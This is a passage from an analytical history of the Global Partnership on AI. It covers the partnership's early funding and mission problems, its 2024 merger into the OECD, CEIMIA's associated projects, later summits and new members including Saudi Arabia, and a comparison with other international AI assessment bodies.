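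His second complaint was about money. He wrote that governments find it nearly impossible to pay another government's centre, and that the founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent changes of staff. Britain and Singapore did manage to fund CEIMIA, a non-profit organisation, but they paid for particular projects, which did not give the partnership a dependable budget. Wyckoff thought that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. Montreal's public grant and outside funding together came to very roughly four million a year, not counting Paris or the secretariat, so the partnership probably lacked predictable funding more than it lacked money. The members seem to have agreed, since ministers hoped in their Tokyo declaration, which ActuIA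 published, that the new rules would "pave the way for a financial mechanism" for projects.

Wyckoff considered confusion about the mission the most fundamental problem, and the evidence strongly supports him. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy, he wrote, and were frustrated to find that governments wanted only practical tools from them. Michael Kratsios had said in 2020 that the partnership would not set standards. Two years later Joanna Shields, a former British minister who chaired the experts, wrote in her foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* that the partnership's role was to "set the standards for using this rapidly-developing technology". She also urged the partnership to trust the experts and listen to them. In the same report, the experts recommended that governments consider regulating AI and rethink how data protection laws treat people's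 rights over data. That same month, the Council had approved rules that steered the partnership away from policy.

Governments were not consistent either. The United States had insisted on a narrow scope, but after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, American officials encouraged Martinez to drop the usual schedule and quickly provide something like an assessment of the new risks. She held a "town hall" for experts and members on 15 May 2023, and many of the members' questions were about policy: gaps in regulation, legal liability, copyright, and whether large language models needed broader requirements.

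Martinez added that she could react because, as the new chair, she had a direct relationship with one of the members. This suggests that most experts had little contact with the governments they were supposed to help. That September the partnership brought 59 government delegates and 19 experts together in Montreal to design projects. CEIMIA had proposed such a workshop in previous years, and Martinez wrote that the experts and the centres had "fought hard for it".

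The partnership produced many outputs. CEIMIA counted 50 from 28 projects, and the experts counted 18 projects in 2023 alone. The charge that there was a "dearth of useful outputs" therefore depends on whether they were useful, and it is harder to establish whether anyone used them. In 2022 the experts' main request was for governments to choose projects to adopt and help expand, which suggests that governments were not already doing so. When the G7 asked the partnership in May 2023 for practical projects on generative AI, Martinez replied with 18 solutions but described them as in the pipeline.

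Wyckoff compared this with the work of the OECD's own experts, who over the same years had produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. Governments had wanted practical tools like these from the partnership, but its most influential product, the detection proposal, was a recommendation for a law. Even members who did not accept Wyckoff's whole account could see that they were supporting two expert networks on the same subject, with two sets of meetings in the same organisation. Their merger plan, GPAI (2024), listed lower costs and less duplication among its aims.

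## The merger with the OECD and the partnership since, 2024 to 2026

The agreement under which the OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members spent much of that year trying to negotiate a new one with the OECD, but failed and extended the old one to 30 June 2024. The secretariat gave this account in the concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024), but did not explain why the talks failed.

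A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024 and came up with two options. The partnership could keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March. Less than four months were left, and a new secretariat would have needed a host, a legal agreement and a budget. A joint body could use the OECD's staff, rules and financing, with no new agreement to negotiate.

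The last steps were hurried. In June the officials on the Executive Council asked for a clearer account of the centres' role, and one member wanted assurances about equal treatment and control of the budget. The officials approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object; any who did not would be counted as consenting. The hosting arrangement expired two days later.

Ministers announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they recalled their December 2023 commitment to strengthen the partnership's "unique and independent identity". The merger kept the partnership's name but left its independence much less secure.

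### The new structure

The new body, which the documents call the integrated partnership, joined all 38 OECD countries with Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. That made 44 countries, by the OECD's count, plus the European Union. Sixteen of the countries had not belonged to the old partnership. Under the concept note, the work is divided among four bodies:

- The Council consists of ministers, who normally meet once a year to set the general direction and endorse the Plenary's decisions. The country in the chair pays for the meeting.
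- The Plenary is the main working body. Officials from every member meet at least twice a year to agree the work programme and budget, admit new members and approve publications.
- The Steering Group prepares proposals for the Plenary, meeting about once a month, but cannot decide anything. It includes interested governments, the centres, the heads of the expert groups, and representatives of business, trade unions and civil society.
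- The expert community combines the Multistakeholder Experts Group with the OECD's own network of AI experts. It has more than 500 members, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Governments nominate experts and the secretariat can invite others, with no fixed term.

The Plenary decides by consensus, so a single government can block a report. Experts attend as observers and can speak, but they have no say in the decision. The 2022 rule had instead left the final text to the working group. Governments now approve the partnership's reports, as they do the IPCC's, but scientists write the IPCC's reports, while OECD staff write the partnership's in consultation with the experts.

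The merger also ended the old restriction on policy, and the Plenary's work now explicitly includes policy analysis, guidance and frameworks. Experts who had wanted to advise governments could now do so, but every government had to agree to any advice they published.

The partnership's finances became simpler. Members had each been making voluntary contributions of 54,000 euros a year to the secretariat, or about 1.6 million in total if all 29 paid. Most of the money now comes from a steadier source, the OECD's core budget for AI, to which every OECD country already contributes. Countries outside that budget pay 20,000 euros a year. Six such countries would bring in only 120,000 euros, so the partnership depends on the OECD for nearly all of its secretariat's funding.

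It also limits the promise that all members take part on an "equal footing". India and Brazil have the same rights in the Plenary as France or Canada, and can help approve the partnership's budget there. But that budget is part of the OECD's, which only OECD members adopt.

### What the centres kept and lost

The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo each kept a seat on the Steering Group and became observers in the Plenary, and their own governments continued to fund them. When the merger was announced, the OECD (2024) promised them "an active role". They now need the Plenary's approval to put the partnership's name on their work. For other work, the concept note created an "affiliated brand", with a different logo that would show the connection.

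CEIMIA's project on government data is one example. Governments hold a lot of data that could be useful for AI, but legal uncertainty and incompatible systems make it hard to share. According to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* for 2024–25, the project first surveyed what data governments had and what made sharing it difficult, then produced a roadmap with checklists for sharing data safely. Jigawa State in Nigeria, Türkiye's digital transformation office and Uruguay's e-government agency tried out the roadmap.

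If CEIMIA proposed the roadmap today as part of the approved programme, it would take the idea to the Steering Group, and the Plenary would have to add it to the work programme. The OECD secretariat would then draft an outline with the relevant experts, collect comments from the Steering Group and the Plenary, and write the full document. Members would receive it three weeks before a Plenary meeting, and all of them would have to agree before the OECD published it with both logos. The Plenary meets twice a year, so this could easily take a year, though members can also approve documents in writing between meetings.

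Under the affiliated brand, CEIMIA would describe the project to members through the secretariat, and they would have three weeks to comment. The concept note provides for no vote at this stage. CEIMIA would then find the money, run the trials, write the roadmap and publish it. This is quicker, and it suits a project with trials in Nigeria and Uruguay, which are not members. But no government would have endorsed the result, so a ministry deciding whether to use the roadmap would have to rely on CEIMIA's reputation.

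CEIMIA has concentrated on this second route since the merger. The centres call the projects "associated" with GPAI and choose them with the help of a yearly innovation workshop. At the workshop Inria hosted in Paris in May 2024, about 120 people worked out ten project ideas on subjects such as AI safety and sustainable agriculture. The centres signed a cooperation agreement afterwards. NICT's workshop in Tokyo in May 2025 attracted 140 people from 36 countries. The fourth workshop, in Brazil in May 2026, attracted 75 people from over fifteen countries, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026).

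Some of this work is being used. The British-funded database on carbon neutrality became Weave, an open platform with more than two billion rows of smart-meter data from over two million British homes. People in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it. By March 2025 CEIMIA counted more than 60 organisations that had tested or adopted results from its projects since 2021. That is better evidence of use than the partnership had offered before, although the count includes organisations that only tested the results.

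The centres still serve national interests too. In 2024–25, 86% of CEIMIA's projects had a partner from Quebec or elsewhere in Canada. After the workshop in Brazil, CEIMIA wrote that the themes, which included AI literacy and data sovereignty, reflected Canadian priorities, and that it would align its future work with Canada's new AI strategy. The founders lost control of the central programme in the merger but can still run their own projects alongside it.

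### From Belgrade to New Delhi

The first Plenary met on 12 and 13 November 2024, and ministers met in Belgrade three weeks later. In the Belgrade Declaration, GPAI (2024), they listed subjects for future work, including employment, intellectual property, biotechnology and the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries. They also confirmed that the body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

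The larger membership did not agree on everything. In New Delhi in July, ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD's Recommendation on AI and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. When someone suggested mentioning the UNESCO text in Belgrade, the chair replied that members were "not fully aligned" on it, according to the meeting's summary record (GPAI, 2025). The declaration leaves it out. One delegation also needed more time for internal approvals, and the Government of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024) dates the declaration's formal adoption to 26 December.

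The partnership featured prominently in Paris the following February, around France's AI Action Summit. On 7 February the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, as announced in the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025). The framework lets companies that develop advanced AI report on how they follow the code. There was also an event on AI safety research and international governance, linked to SAFE, the partnership's project on the safety of generative AI (OECD, 2025).

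Two days later France hosted a ministerial meeting of the partnership. Macron, Trudeau and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented the conclusions, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. Macron and Trudeau had proposed an international panel in 2018, and the OECD now ran the partnership.

Slovakia planned to host the next summit in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November 2025, with a Council meeting and a "Bratislava Declaration" to guide the work for 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). The summit does not seem to have happened as planned. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, described three events in Bratislava that week: a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no declaration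 since Belgrade.

At the November 2025 Plenary, officials discussed AI agents, computing capacity and how to measure AI, while the centres presented their projects and worked on plans for 2027, according to CEIMIA (2026).

Ministers met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea in the chair. The summary, GPAI (2026), lists their priorities:

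- a broader database of national AI policies, with new live data on computing capacity and investment;
- wider use of the Hiroshima reporting framework;
- further analysis of AI agents and other new developments;
- more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI;
- a policy toolkit, which countries outside the partnership would help to write;
- a study of AI's effects on agriculture and other sectors.

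The OECD was already doing much of this work or would probably have done it anyway. The database and the catalogue are part of its AI observatory, and the Hiroshima framework came from the G7. The centres' work appears separately, in a short paragraph on pilots, competitions and activities for young people. The merger added members and experts to the OECD's programme, and most of the work under the old partnership's name became OECD work.

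### Malta and Saudi Arabia

At the February meeting, the partnership welcomed the first two countries to join since the merger, bringing the total to 46. Malta had announced its admission a week earlier. In *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), its Ministry for the Economy cited access to international expertise, benefits for start-ups and a chance to influence how AI develops.

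Saudi Arabia was a much harder case. Besides paying the fee, a new member must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and demonstrate "a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. It must continue to meet these three conditions after joining.

Saudi Arabia does not appear to meet the human rights condition at home. The country is an absolute monarchy without national elections, and its courts have imposed long prison sentences for posts on social media. This record is directly relevant to how the government uses AI, because AI makes it cheaper to monitor what people write. In Belgrade, members had reaffirmed "individual liberty, values of democracy, the rule of law" among their core values.

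Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, who heads the Saudi data and AI authority, argued that Saudi membership would extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East and align the region's priorities with international standards. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which relayed the official Saudi news agency, added that the kingdom had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's observatory, the third-highest number in the world. That number shows an active government, but not whether the policies protect anyone's rights.

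Ministers defended expansion in general terms, as a way to bring more national and regional perspectives into an approach based on shared values. Their case is reasonable, since a government that joins accepts standards that others can hold it to, and a partnership limited to established democracies would have little influence over how AI develops elsewhere. But the partnership admits members by consensus, so every existing member, including France and Canada, either accepted that Saudi Arabia met the conditions or chose not to insist on them.

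Saudi Arabia's membership also weakens the original explanation for leaving out China. In 2020 Cédric O argued for common Western rules as an alternative to a Chinese model of state control. Democratic values alone now seem unlikely to explain China's absence, and geopolitical rivalry looks like a larger part of the reason.

### Who does the job proposed in 2018

France and Canada originally wanted independent experts to assess AI research and report to governments. Two newer efforts now come closer to this than the partnership does. The first is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The second is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025.

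| | GPAI since 2024 | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Policy analysis, practical tools and projects, based on the OECD AI Principles | Review the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, without recommending policies | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year, without prescribing policies |
| Authors | OECD staff with the expert community; the centres for associated projects | Independent experts led by Bengio | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
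| Final say on the text | Governments, by consensus | Bengio and the writers | The panel |
| Countries involved | 46, plus the European Union | About 30 nominated advisers to the first edition, including China | All UN members, through the General Assembly |

The safety report has the independence that France and Canada asked for in June 2018, but covers a narrower range of subjects than they intended. The UN panel is closer to Macron's "IPCC for AI". It has a broad scope, includes countries from every region and assesses evidence without prescribing policy, a separation that the 2018 mandate lacked. Its reports also feed into a political process. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommended in November that the diplomats preparing the next UN dialogue on AI use the panel's work as a guide.

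Neither body grew out of the partnership, though people connected with it took part in both. Bengio co-chaired the partnership's responsible AI group before he led the safety report, but he was already one of the world's best-known AI researchers, so governments would have known of him without it.

The UN panel has a more direct link, through CEIMIA. The centre belonged to the consultative network of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended a scientific panel in its final report of September 2024. CEIMIA commented on the body's interim report, briefed the body and joined an exercise to assess AI risks. But the interim report had already discussed the IPCC as a model for assessing AI, so CEIMIA's comments cannot have been the source of the idea.
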